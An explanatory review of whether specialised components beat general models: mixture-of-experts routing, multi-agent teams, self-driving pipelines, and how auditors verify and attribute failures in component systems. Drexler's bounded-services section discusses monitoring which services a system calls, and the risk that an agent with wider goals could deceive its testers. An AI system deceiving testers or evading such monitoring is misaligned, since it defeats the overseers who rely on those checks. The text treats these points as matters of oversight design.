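"Mixtral of Experts" (2024) found little sign that the model's experts specialise in particular subjects, and suggested that the gate responds more to syntax than to subject matter. "OLMoE: Open Mixture-of-Experts Language Models", by contrast, reported experts that specialise in particular domains. Studies published in 2026 have tried to explain the difference.

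Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, support the sceptical view. They gave three models multiple-choice questions from nine broad subjects and recorded how much weight the gates gave each expert. In the layers they highlight, a "standing committee" of two to five experts received between 30% and 70.5% of the weight, whatever the subject. When they compared the top experts for pairs of subjects, the average overlap was about 0.87. (Overlap here is the number of experts on both lists divided by the number on either list, so two lists of eight that share seven experts score 0.78.)

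The method may exaggerate how similar the subjects are. By default, Wang and colleagues recorded the gates' weights only at the last token of each question. If all the questions end with the same word or punctuation mark, a gate that responds to individual tokens will choose similar experts for every subject. When the researchers disabled the committee in one layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite, the share of correct answers fell from 39% to between 3% and 12% in the examples they give. They acknowledge that they did not systematically compare this with disabling other experts, so the test shows that the model depends on these experts but not whether they matter more than others.

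Herbst and colleagues looked at the experts' outputs and found narrower specialities. They collected passages in which an expert had a large effect, asked one language model to describe what the expert did, and had another check whether the description fitted new passages. Most descriptions scored above 0.8 out of 1. One expert handles the endings of chemical terms, another closes brackets in the typesetting language LaTeX, and a third deals with patents and legal citations. The third resembles a subject specialist, but Herbst and colleagues conclude that most experts perform a particular task rather than cover a whole field.

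Researchers wrote test sentences for 30 OLMoE experts, based on descriptions of those experts. In most cases, the expert was among the eight in its layer that contributed most to the expected word. Since only eight of the 64 experts run for each token, an expert chosen at random would be among them at most an eighth of the time. The researchers also report that when a sentence was written for a different expert, the gate left the tested expert out 80% of the time. But a gate choosing at random would leave out any given expert 87.5% of the time, so this result doesn't show that experts ignore unrelated text.

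They also measured how far each expert's tokens differed from the average for its layer, using between 10 and 5,000 categories of token. The difference was much larger with 5,000 categories, which they take as evidence of narrow specialities. However, splitting broad categories can reveal new differences without hiding existing ones, so the measure tends to rise with the number of categories even if experts also specialise by field.

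In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (November 2026), Zhou, Zheng and colleagues offered a way to reconcile these findings by studying the individual neurons inside the experts. They used nine groups of text, covering chat, mathematics, medicine, Chinese and code. For each group, they identified the 6.25% of neurons in each layer that contributed most to the layer's output. Two samples from the same group shared 58% to 74% of these neurons, depending on the model, compared with 15% to 24% for samples from different groups. Random selections would share about 6%.

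These neurons are spread unevenly over many experts. On average, 13% to 23% of experts held 66% to 83% of the neurons that mattered for only one group of text. The gates also sent these experts a larger share of tokens from their own group than from other groups. The difference was 26 percentage points in Qwen3-30B-A3B, but less than 4 points in an older Qwen model. Zhou and colleagues conclude that an expert usually handles several fields but receives more tokens from some than from others. A researcher could therefore find either shared or specialised experts, depending on what they measured.

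Some of this specialisation is by format or language rather than subject. Samples with the same content but different formats, multiple-choice or free text, shared only 35% of their important neurons, while samples in the same format shared more than 60%. *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026) found that 56.2% of the experts in a Qwen model had a measurable preference for either Hebrew or English, compared with about a quarter in a Nemotron model. A person would recognise a preference for Hebrew as a speciality, but the gate's designers did not assign it.

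### Designs that force specialisation

A system that learns how to divide work among its modules may divide it poorly. Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie tested this in 2022 on artificial tasks with separate rules, for which they knew the ideal division. Networks did best when the researchers assigned each module its own rule. Networks that had to learn the assignment often failed to find the ideal one, and some overused a few modules.

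DeepSeek's models mildly encourage specialisation by including shared experts that process every token, so that the others don't each have to learn the same general patterns. Wang and colleagues still found a standing committee among the other experts in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, although the doubt about their use of the last token applies here too.

FlexOlmo, which the Allen Institute for AI introduced in 2025, lets several organisations contribute to one model without sharing their data. Each starts with the same public model and trains an expert on its own data, while the public model's parameters stay fixed. The fixed model gives the experts a common reference point, so developers can combine them in one network without training them together. Users can later leave out an expert, for instance if they no longer have permission to use its data.

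FlexOlmo's experts have recognisable specialities because people chose their training data. The gate also uses that data, sending each token to experts whose training data resembles the text. Resemblance is still only a feature in Rice's sense, so two passages that look alike may need different experts.

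## Do systems of specialised components outperform a single general model?

A router chooses among models that could all attempt the same question, but in many AI products the parts have different jobs. One searches a database, another writes code, and a third runs the code to see whether it works. Matei Zaharia and colleagues named such products compound AI systems in a 2024 blog post from Berkeley's AI research lab. The survey *Compound AI Systems Optimization* (2025) gives their definition, which is systems that "tackle AI tasks using multiple interacting components". Another survey, *From Standalone LLMs to Integrated Intelligence* (2025), adds that fine-tuning a single model doesn't make it a compound system.

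A fair comparison between a system of specialised components and a single model would give both the same total computation, the same data and tools, and equally careful tuning, but few studies meet all three conditions.

### The case for components

Zaharia and colleagues argued that improving the system often produces better results faster than improving the model. In their example, a model solves 30% of programming-contest problems, and tripling its training budget would raise this to 35%. Having the same model write many solutions and testing each one might raise it to 80%. Most of that gain depends on having good tests, and the system also uses far more computation per problem than a single attempt.

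*Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (Belcak et al., 2025) makes a different case, based on cost. An agent is a program in which a language model repeatedly chooses an action, such as a web search, and reads the result. Belcak and colleagues say that most of an agent's calls to its language model are narrow and repetitive, so a small model trained for each kind of call would be good enough. By "small" they mean able to run at a practical speed on a consumer device, which in 2025 meant fewer than about 10 billion parameters. They estimate that a 7-billion-parameter model is 10 to 30 times cheaper to run than one with 70 to 175 billion. They recommend recording an agent's calls, training small models on the records, and keeping a large model for open-ended reasoning.

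The paper comes from the chip maker Nvidia, which also developed two of the small model families the paper recommends. Its evidence is mostly benchmark results from separate papers, whose models differ in training data and tuning. Some of these results compare newer models with older ones. SmolLM2, with at most 1.7 billion parameters, matches 70-billion-parameter models from two years earlier, but it is also a general model, so the comparison provides little evidence about specialists. A more relevant example is xLAM-2-8B, which beat GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 at calling tools.

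Cheaper operation is also the main benefit in *Design Methodology and Performance Trade-offs Management for Distributed and Compound AI Systems* (2026). Its three compound systems, for vision and language tasks, performed about as well as single large models, with up to 60% less delay and up to 71% lower cost.

### Medical models against general ones

In 2023 Google's Med-PaLM 2, a language model with extra medical training, scored 86.5% on MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Later that year Harsha Nori and colleagues at Microsoft reached 90.2% with GPT-4, without extra medical training. Their method, Medprompt, shows the model similar questions with worked answers and takes the most common answer from several runs, shuffling the answer options each time.

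Computation and tuning both differed, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of medical training. Medprompt also counts as a compound system under Zaharia and colleagues' definition, so the specialised model lost to a general model with components around it.

Daniel Jeong and colleagues ran a better-controlled test in *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (2024). They compared medical language models with the general models they were built from, choosing the best prompt for each model separately. When the prompt included three worked examples, the medical version was better in 12.1% of comparisons, tied in 49.8% and was worse in 38.2%. The medical versions had an advantage in data and computation because they had received additional training.

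Specialising in medicine rarely helped here, although Goldfeder and colleagues expect a system to gain more by concentrating on a narrow task. The general models had probably already learned from a great deal of medical text. Specialised models may still outperform general ones on tasks that general training covers less well, as the time-series models outperformed TabPFN-3.5 in forecasting.

### Teams of agents

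The largest controlled comparison of single agents with teams is by Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. In its revised version it covers 260 configurations, which combine nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, six benchmarks and five arrangements. (One model was no longer available for two of the benchmarks.)

One arrangement is a single agent. In an independent team, three agents work separately, and the system joins their outputs without comparing them or taking a vote. In a centralised team, an orchestrator agent assigns work to three others and checks what they return. In a decentralised team, three agents debate over several rounds. A hybrid team has an orchestrator and also lets the other agents exchange messages.

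The table gives the average share of tasks solved, rounded to whole percentages.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Independent team | Centralised team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 35% | 55% | 63% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (research on the web) | 32% | 21% | 32% |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 63% | 56% | 62% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 52% | 44% | 51% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34% | 35% | 28% |
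| PlanCraft (crafting items in Minecraft) | 57% | 17% | 28% |

Every kind of team did better than a single agent on financial analysis and worse on PlanCraft and SWE-bench Verified. Decentralised teams scored slightly higher than single agents on office tasks, at 66%, and web research, at 35%. The software and command-line benchmarks used only 20 tasks per configuration, so small differences there could easily be due to chance.

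Records of individual runs suggest why the results vary so much. In a merger analysis, one agent can read the news and regulatory decisions while another reads company filings and a third looks at operations. To craft a diorite wall in Minecraft, a single agent looks up the recipe, moves the stone into place and crafts the wall. A centralised team assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third, although looking up the recipe takes one step and every agent could already see the inventory.

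Kim and colleagues used the same prompts and tools throughout and did not tune the prompts for each model. They report an equal number of reasoning tokens for every arrangement, about 4,800 per task on average, but other figures in the paper are hard to reconcile with this. Single agents and centralised teams had almost the same success rate overall, yet single agents had about three times as many successes per 1,000 tokens. That implies that the centralised teams used about three times as many tokens, which would have given them an advantage.

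### How errors grew

Kim and colleagues also estimated how much each arrangement amplifies errors.

| Arrangement | Turns per task | Error amplification | Coordination failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 7.2 | 1.0 | none possible |
| Independent | 11.4 | 17.2 | 0% |
| Decentralised | 26.1 | 7.8 | 3.2% |
| Centralised | 27.7 | 4.4 | 1.8% |
| Hybrid | 44.3 | 5.1 | 12.4% |

Independent teams failed about 1.2 times as often as single agents (on 63% of tasks, compared with 53%), not 17 times as often. The amplification figure of 17.2 is an estimate, from the text of each run, of the extra work that coordination failures cause. It is hard to interpret for independent teams, which don't coordinate and so had no coordination failures. Amplification also had no significant relation to performance once Kim and colleagues accounted for other differences between arrangements.

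Their breakdown by type of error is easier to interpret. Single agents left out information they had already established in 15.8% to 25.2% of cases. The rate was 24.1% for independent teams but only 8.3% for centralised ones, whose orchestrator checks the workers' results before combining them. Letting the workers message each other as well seems to have caused other errors. Hybrid teams often misread messages or took on conflicting tasks, and their rounding errors accumulated more than a single agent's did.

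### Is there a 45% rule?

Kim and colleagues' rule of thumb for engineers is that a team of agents is worth trying if a single agent solves fewer than about 45% of the tasks, and tends to reduce performance above that. In 15 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark they tested, the rule correctly predicted whether the best team would beat the single agent.

The statistical evidence for the 45% threshold is weak. The threshold comes from dividing an estimated effect of team size, 0.040, by another coefficient, 0.236. The 95% interval for the team-size effect runs from −0.074 to 0.155, so the true threshold could be far from 45%. Kim and colleagues say their most robust finding is this saturation effect, in which teams help less as single agents get better. But the result they cite shows only that performance is higher on tasks where single agents do better. The term that would show saturation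 was not significant under their stricter test.

Chance can also make such a rule look right. Suppose a single agent and a team each solve 45% of tasks in the long run. On a sample of 20 tasks, the single agent might solve 11 and the team nine, so the team seems to hurt a strong agent. On another sample of 20, the single agent might solve seven and the team nine, so the team seems to help a weak one.

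The researchers also tested web research with three newer models that they hadn't used to fit their equation. GPT-5.2 solved 45% of tasks alone and 48% in its best team, while Gemini 3.0 Pro went from 36% to 50% and Gemini 3.0 Flash from 34% to 48%. Better models can therefore still benefit from working in teams. The equation predicted that a hybrid team would be best for all three models, but it wasn't best for any of them.

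### A stronger single agent

Many studies that compare a team of agents with a single agent let the team do more computation. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, gave both sides the same limit on thinking tokens, the tokens a model uses to reason before it answers. They compared one agent with five kinds of team, using four models and questions that require combining several facts.

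With a limit of 500 tokens, the single agent averaged 39.0%, a pair of debating agents 38.0%, and a chain of agents working in sequence 37.6%. Splitting the question into parallel subtasks gave 34.2%. Tran and Kiela report that the single agent was best or statistically tied with the best at every limit except 100 tokens, which is too few for useful reasoning. They define a tie generously, as any overlap between two confidence intervals. With Gemini 2.5 Pro at the 500-token limit, two kinds of team scored 66.0% on one set of questions, and the single agent scored 60.0%.

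Tran and Kiela explain the result with a theorem from information theory, the data processing inequality:

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

Here Y is the right answer, C is everything the single agent can see, and M is the message that one team member passes to another. I(Y; C) measures how much information C contains about Y. Because M is produced from C, it can't contain more information about Y than C does. An agent with all of C could write the same message and use it as the second agent would, so its best possible error rate is no higher than the team's.

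The theorem assumes that the single agent makes perfect use of the information it receives. Language models often miss relevant facts in long or cluttered texts, so a team that filters the text first could outperform a single model. The theorem also doesn't cover teams in which a member obtains new information, for example by searching a database that the single agent never consults.

*Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) compared teams of agents that all run on the same model with a single agent that performs each role in turn within one conversation. The single agent performed as well as the teams and cost less to run, because the model could reuse its stored calculations for text it had already processed. So assigning different roles to copies of one model may add little to what one copy can do by itself.

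Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, tested the 45% rule in simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. Their team of agents had an orchestrator that talked to the customer, an agent that used the database and an agent that advised on company policy. They limited the team's output tokens based on how many the single agent used, and registered their plan in advance.

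The team did worse than the single agent in 12 of the 13 valid combinations of model and company, and tied in the other. In the main analysis, it trailed by an average of 28 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 12 to 44. In the two combinations where the rule predicted a benefit, the team lost by 13 and 22 points. Without the token limit, it could at best match the single agent, using 5.5 times as many tokens as the single agent typically did.

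However, the team had a serious design fault. The orchestrator planned without seeing the descriptions of the database tools, which only the database agent had, and about three quarters of its orders to change the database were not carried out exactly as written. Yang and Shi disclose this and say they built a fix but did not rerun the full experiment. Their results are therefore stronger evidence against this team than against teams in general. When a different model played the simulated customer, the team won by 10 points instead of tying.

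### Self-driving cars

Engineers working on automated driving have faced the same choice for longer. In the traditional pipeline, a perception component turns sensor readings into a list of objects with positions and speeds. A prediction component estimates where each object will go, and a planning component chooses the car's path. An end-to-end network instead learns to produce a path from sensor readings, and training adjusts all its parts to improve the driving.

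The pipeline loses information at each interface. Suppose the perception component estimates a 70% probability that a shape by the kerb is a bin and a 30% probability that it is a crouching child. If the interface passes on only the most likely label, the planner receives "bin" without the 30% chance of a child, which would be a strong reason to slow down.

End-to-end training avoids this but may need much more data. Shai Shalev-Shwartz, co-author of the textbook theorem, and Amnon Shashua showed in 2016 that in some cases end-to-end training requires exponentially more examples than training meaningful components separately. Both men work for Mobileye, which sells driving systems built from components. They did not show that ordinary driving is one of these cases.

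Yihan Hu and colleagues proposed a compromise in *Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving* (2023). Their network, UniAD, keeps separate modules for perception, prediction and planning, but the modules exchange lists of numbers that the network has learned, instead of finished labels. A network learns by calculating how a small change in each parameter would affect the final error, and *Compound AI Systems Optimization* notes that most compound systems contain components that don't allow this calculation. UniAD's modules allow it because of the way they exchange information, so engineers can train them all together to improve the final path.

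UniAD was tested by comparing its planned paths with recordings of human drivers, and its results looked strong. But in 2024 Zhiqi Li and colleagues showed that a simple network could do about as well on this test without camera images, using little more than the car's own speed and motion, because the car drives straight in most of the recordings. A largely rule-based planner by Daniel Dauner and colleagues won a 2023 competition that simulated the consequences of each decision. However, the competition gave planners a list of the surrounding objects, so it didn't test how much a pipeline loses when perception is uncertain.

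Developers of self-driving cars have moved towards learned systems but haven't agreed on a design. Tesla said in 2024 that version 12 of its driver-assistance software replaced more than 300,000 lines of code with an end-to-end network. In December 2025 Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, described a system whose components exchange learned features and can train together. The system also produces explicit descriptions of objects and road features, and a separate layer checks the planned path. We can't tell from the companies' safety records which design is better, because their cars also differ in sensors, maps and the roads they use.

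### Which tasks are worth dividing?

A task is well suited to division among agents if they can do their parts with little communication, as in the financial analysis. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) estimates that communication uses about two tokens for every token in a message, since one agent writes it and another reads it. Suppose five agents work in sequence with a total budget of 10,000 tokens, and each of the four handovers takes a 500-token message. The messages use 4,000 tokens, which leaves each agent 1,200 for its own work, whereas a single agent could use all 10,000 on the task.

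Adding agents can still help if enough of the work can be done in parallel. When Kim and colleagues varied the team size, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), teams building web applications used the fewest tokens per agent with about eight agents. Total token use still rose with every increase in team size, and tokens per agent don't measure the quality of the applications.

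Dividing a task is also safer when the intermediate results can be checked. If a task has ten steps, each is right 95% of the time and errors are independent, all ten are right only 60% of the time. Now add a checker after each step that accepts 90% of right results and 10% of wrong ones, and have the system repeat a step until the checker accepts it. By Aksu's formula, each accepted step is right 99.4% of the time, and the whole chain about 94%. This assumes that the checker's mistakes are independent of the solver's. Yang and Shi report that when other researchers added a component that checks a customer-service agent's actions against the conversation, the share of airline tasks solved on all of four attempts rose by 6 to 12 percentage points. The systems compared did not use equal amounts of computation. A single agent can use a checker too, so the benefit comes from having checkable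 results, which dividing the task may make easier to produce.

The third good reason is that the parts need different data or tools. A language model can't replace a database of current prices, and a hospital may be unable to send patient records to an outside model. Having many tools is not enough reason by itself. Kim and colleagues found signs that teams are at a greater disadvantage on tasks with many tools, although this result too was no longer statistically significant under their stricter test.

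Mixing models does not guarantee better results either. Kim and colleagues found that on web research, centralised teams that mixed strong and weak models scored an average of 12.6 percentage points lower than teams made up only of the stronger model. In all three model families, weak workers under a strong orchestrator did worse than strong workers under a weak one. This is some evidence against Belcak and colleagues' suggestion that a large model should direct small ones, but their suggestion concerns small models trained for one narrow job, while Kim and colleagues used general models without further training.

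## Does dividing a system into components make it easier to audit?

A system of components that is no more accurate than a single general model may still be worth building if outsiders, such as a regulator's inspectors, a customer's safety staff or an insurer, can check it more easily. This benefit depends on what passes between the components and on whether they behave in use as they did in testing, although popular advocates of specialists treat it as automatic.

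### What an auditor gains

Suppose a hospital uses three components to process handwritten prescriptions. A reader turns the scan into text, an extractor finds the drug and dose in the text, and a checker compares the dose with a table of safe limits. An auditor can test the checker alone by giving it doses just above and just below each limit. If one general model turned scans directly into orders, the auditor could only submit scans and examine the orders.

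Testing the components separately also takes fewer tests. If the reader must handle 50 styles of handwriting and the checker has limits for 200 drugs, testing every combination would take 10,000 tests, but 50 tests of the reader and 200 of the checker cover every style and every drug. This shortcut is valid only if the handwriting can affect the checker solely through the text.

When the system orders the wrong dose, the intermediate outputs show where the error began. If the scan shows 5 mg but the text has 50 mg, the reader misread it. The hospital can replace the reader and keep the other components, and if it bought the reader from another company, the auditor knows whom to ask about it. The extractor has only the reader's text to work from, whereas a general model can write out its reasoning but may not have reached its answer by those steps.

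### Drexler's case for bounded services

The fullest statement of this hope is *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), which argues that highly capable AI need not be a single agent with goals of its own. It could instead be a large collection of services, each performing a bounded task such as translating a text or designing a machine part. Some services would develop new ones, so the collection could eventually do anything a general agent could.

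Drexler thought it unwise to expect neural networks to become transparent, so he proposed controlling and monitoring what enters and leaves each component. Developers could test vision or language components separately, test the whole system too, and reuse the components that had proved reliable. Separate tests would be easier to interpret, because a component with no wider goals would have no incentive to deceive the tester. Monitors could also watch which services a system uses. A system that organises food production would normally use services for cooking and delivery, so a request to a service that can synthesise neurotoxins might trigger a warning.

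His strongest argument is that a component can't pass on information it doesn't have, however it encodes its messages. If a fact is missing from its inputs in both training and use, and the component can't infer it, the fact will be missing from its outputs too. An auditor can rely on this without understanding the network. However, it helps little when the components are language models trained on a large share of the public web, as they often are today, because restricting what they receive during use doesn't remove what they learned in training.

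Richard Ngo (2019), in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, objected that powerful services are hard to make safe individually, and that weak ones are hard to combine into a system that can compete with a unified agent. He also doubted that complex tasks divide neatly. For example, writing his critique required him to keep updating an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, and he didn't see how separate services for understanding ideas and writing essays could share that work. Ngo accepted that advanced AI might be modular. But he expected modules that learn their own roles and interfaces to outperform ones whose roles and interfaces people can understand, because end-to-end training was already beating other approaches on simpler tasks.

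Later developments have partly supported both of them. Developers of self-driving cars have moved towards components that exchange learned features, as Ngo would expect, but teams of language-model agents usually exchange ordinary text, which an auditor can read. Four years after the report, Drexler judged in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years* that his model fitted reality quite well, although language models were very different from anything he had anticipated. He had also accepted from the start that perverse interactions among services would probably be routine, and components that testers judge safe separately can be unsafe together.

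### Verifying one component at a time

Engineers can use a formal method called assume-guarantee reasoning to draw conclusions about a whole system from its parts. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) describes how they verify each component separately, using assumptions about the rest of the system.

Suppose a car needs 30 metres to stop. One component estimates the distance to the nearest obstacle, and another applies the brakes when the estimate falls to 32 metres. To verify the braking component, engineers assume that the estimate is never more than 2 metres too high. By the time an obstacle is 30 metres away, the estimate is at most 32 metres, so the car has begun to brake and will stop in time. To verify the distance component, they show that its estimates stay within this limit. If both checks succeed, the car always stops in time,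 and nobody has had to analyse the two components together.

*Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) writes such claims as triples. The triple ⟨A, M, P⟩ means that component M has property P whenever assumption A holds. In the car, A is the limit on the error and P is stopping in time, so the argument is:

⟨A, braking, P⟩ and ⟨true, distance, A⟩ imply ⟨true, braking with distance, P⟩

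The word "true" means that a claim needs no assumption. The paper similarly divides an autonomous system into two parts. One contains the controller and the system's physical movement, which established techniques can analyse. The other contains the sensor and the perception component, which are hard to analyse precisely.

Engineers can seldom prove that a neural network's guarantee always holds. They usually test the network on a sample of inputs, which shows only how often the guarantee holds for inputs like those in the sample. Suppose the hospital's extractor finds the right dose in 99% of test texts. It makes no mistakes on clean text but fails on 10% of texts with misread characters, which make up a tenth of the test set. If the hospital has an old scanner, half of the texts that the reader sends may contain misread characters. The extractor would then be right only 95% of the time,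 so its error rate would be five times what the test showed, even though nobody had changed the extractor.

Components can also affect their own future inputs. If a controller lets the car drift towards the kerb, the camera will take pictures from angles that were rare in the test drives. The perception component may do worse on these pictures, which can make the steering even worse.

An auditor can reduce the problem by testing each component on recorded outputs from the one before it, and repeating the test whenever the earlier component changes. Engineers can also monitor some assumptions while the system runs. For example, the hospital could send any text with unusual characters to a pharmacist. The car's assumption is harder to monitor because it refers to the true distance, which the car doesn't know. A second sensor could provide a check if it doesn't fail in the same conditions as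 the first. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) said significant work was still needed on how to turn a safety case for a neural component into one for the whole system.

### Changing anything changes everything

*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015) argued that machine learning erodes the boundaries on which modular software depends. Engineers use machine learning when they can't express the behaviour they want in ordinary program logic without relying on data. Sculley and colleagues point out that this also makes it hard to enforce a strict boundary by prescribing what a component should do.

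Sculley and colleagues describe a problem they call entanglement, which they sum up as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". If the typical values of one input feature change, a model's use of all the others may change too, whether engineers retrain it from scratch or let it adapt continuously. Adding or removing a feature can have the same effect.

Entanglement makes parts harder to replace. Suppose the car's distance component always reads 2 metres too low, and the braking component has learned to brake when the estimate is 28 metres, because the true distance is then 30. An engineer then installs an accurate distance component. The new component does better in every test run on it alone, but the car now begins to brake at a true distance of 28 metres, which is too late.

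Sculley and colleagues mention isolating models and combining their answers in an ensemble as one remedy, but the effect of changing one model in an ensemble still depends on the errors of the others. Suppose three models answer ten questions by majority vote. The first is wrong on questions 1 and 2, the second on 3 and 4, and the third on 5, 6 and 7. No two models are wrong on the same question, so the vote is right on all ten. If an engineer replaces the third model with one that is wrong only on questions 1 and 3, the new model is more accurate than the old one, but the vote is now wrong on both of those questions. An auditor who tested only the new model could approve it without noticing that the system had become worse.

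### Which component caused the failure?

Even with a complete log, it can be hard to tell which component was at fault. Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, observe that errors in a pipeline can propagate, grow or disappear before the final output. They therefore use people to simulate repairs, a method they tested on a system that writes captions for pictures. In the hospital, people could correct the reader's text by hand, and engineers could measure how much the orders improved before paying for a better reader.

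Simulated repairs don't always show which component is to blame. Suppose the reader turns 5 mg into 50 mg, and the checker, which should reject 50 mg, accepts it. Correcting either mistake would have prevented the wrong order. Researchers who study failures in teams of language-model agents assign blame by different rules. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, blame the earliest error whose correction would have led to success, which here is the reader's. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, blame a later component if it had the job of catching the error and missed it, which here means the checker. A supplier's liability could depend on which rule an auditor uses.

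Zhang and colleagues collected 184 failures from 127 systems in a benchmark called Who&When. Three experts together spent 84 hours identifying the agent and step responsible for each failure, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their judgements. The researchers then gave the logs to GPT-4o and tried three ways of asking it to do the same. The best method for finding the agent was right 53.5% of the time, and the best for finding the step was right 14.2% of the time, compared with about 21% and 12% for random choice. On the longest logs, with 93 to 130 steps, accuracy in finding the step was close to zero.

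More complete logs make failures easier to trace. Chen and colleagues estimate that at least 21% of the failures in Who&When cannot be attributed reliably, because its logs contain what each agent produced but not what it received. For 220 new failures, they also recorded the agents' inputs, the settings and the system's design. This raised accuracy from 54% to 66% in identifying the responsible agent and from 17% to 30% in identifying the faulty step. These figures assume that the investigator knows the right answer to the original task. Without that answer, accuracy was 59% for the agent and 26% for the step.

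*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) improved the analysis itself. Its method uses a language model to map which earlier results each step used, then traces suspicious steps forwards and backwards. In one failure, a team of agents had to count the films that appeared in two rankings. One agent retrieved a correct table at step 12, another overlooked the film *Demon Slayer* in it at step 16, and the team answered five instead of six at step 19. The method identified step 16 as the source of the failure, as the human experts had.

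| Benchmark and method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Who&When, best of three methods with GPT-4o (Zhang and colleagues) | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Who&When, best of the same methods with GLM-5.2 (Deng and colleagues) | 62.5% | 31.5% |
| Who&When, DeFA with GLM-5.2 (Deng and colleagues) | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| Part of Who&When Pro, DeFA with GLM-5.2 (Deng and colleagues) | 85.4% | 80.3% |

The two teams averaged their results differently, so the first row is only roughly comparable with the second. In the GLM-5.2 results, the new method gained about 10 points at identifying the agent and 21 at identifying the step. The last row comes from an easier test. *ReCast* (2026) explains that researchers created the failures in Who&When Pro by inserting an error into a successful run and keeping only the runs that then failed, which gives each failure a clearer cause than failures in service usually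 have. One of the three simple methods found the right step in 69.7% of these cases, compared with 17.9% on the original benchmark.

Finding the step remains harder than finding the agent. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports the same gap for all the methods it compared. This may be partly because more than one answer can be reasonable. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts labelled 289 logs and disagreed about the step in up to about 60% of cases. One analyst may expect the agents to search the web first, while another may accept starting with code. The paper argues that benchmarks with a single official answer make language models look worse at this task than they are.

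Some failures have no single faulty component, so testing each agent alone would not reveal them. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) cites an analysis of more than 1,600 logs in which poor coordination and flaws in the system's design did as much harm as errors by individual models.

An auditor investigating one incident should therefore treat an automatic verdict as a lead. Verdicts are more useful across many incidents. In the one hand-built system that Zhang and colleagues studied, all three of their methods identified the agent responsible for the most failures, even though they were often wrong about individual cases.

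### Parts without a readable interface

Dividing a system into components makes it easier to audit only if the auditor can read what the components exchange. Despite its name, a mixture of experts doesn't meet this condition, because its experts output only lists of numbers. Nobody has specified what the list should be for a given token, so an auditor can't mark it right or wrong, or use assume-guarantee reasoning, which needs a specified property to check.

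A log could record which experts ran, but most experts handle several fields, so it wouldn't show that a medical question had gone to a medical specialist. An auditor can also disable an expert and see how the answers change, although this tests the whole network rather than the expert alone. The same difficulty arises with UniAD's driving modules.

As a partial remedy, Drexler suggests training another network to extract a particular kind of information from the opaque messages. If that network can reconstruct the positions of pedestrians, the messages must contain those positions, though the planning component may not use them. A failed attempt doesn't prove that the information is absent, because a better network might find it.

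Chen and colleagues note that ordinary language is ambiguous, which makes it hard to establish from an agent's messages exactly what it did. For example, "I checked the dose" could mean that the agent looked it up or only that it thought the figure looked normal, so an auditor also needs a record of the agent's tool use.

### When a router chooses the model

A router adds a different problem, because the model that an auditor tests may not be the one that answers users. Suppose a service has a strong model that answers 1% of medical questions wrongly and a cheap one that answers 6% wrongly. An auditor who tests only the strong model will report an error rate of 1%, but if the router sends 70% of the questions to the cheap model, the service's error rate is 4.5%.

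Testing the service through its router helps only if the test questions resemble real ones. Questions from a medical exam may look difficult, so the router might send 90% of them to the strong model. The auditor would then measure an error rate of 1.5%, still only a third of the true figure. (Both calculations assume that each model's error rate is the same for all questions.)

A random sample of real requests avoids this bias, but it includes few answers from models that the router rarely chooses. If a specialist receives 2% of requests, a sample of 1,000 will include about 20 of its answers. Even if all 20 are right, the specialist's true error rate could be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. To show that the rate is below 1%, the auditor needs about 300 tests without a mistake, which is practical only with direct access to the specialist.

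The results can also go out of date without any change to the models. In December 2025, OpenAI stopped automatically switching free users to stronger models, so some requests went to a different model under the same product name, ChatGPT. A new router can also change which questions each specialist receives, as the old scanner did for the extractor. An auditor therefore needs a log of which model answered each request and which version of the router chose it.

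### What the EU's AI Act requires of suppliers

The EU's AI Act requires companies that supply components for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to help the system's provider. Under Article 25(4), the provider and each third-party supplier must have a written agreement. It must specify the information, capabilities, technical access and other assistance the provider needs, based on the "generally acknowledged state of the art", according to the text published by activeMind.legal. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) explains that these components include models and that the agreement is meant to let the provider comply fully with its own obligations. As adopted in 2024, the article exempts suppliers that publish components under a free and open-source licence, unless the component is a general-purpose model.

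Responsibility can also pass from one company to another. The European Commission's *Article 25* page says that a company becomes the provider if it puts its own brand on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. The original provider then no longer has a provider's obligations, but must cooperate and supply the necessary information.

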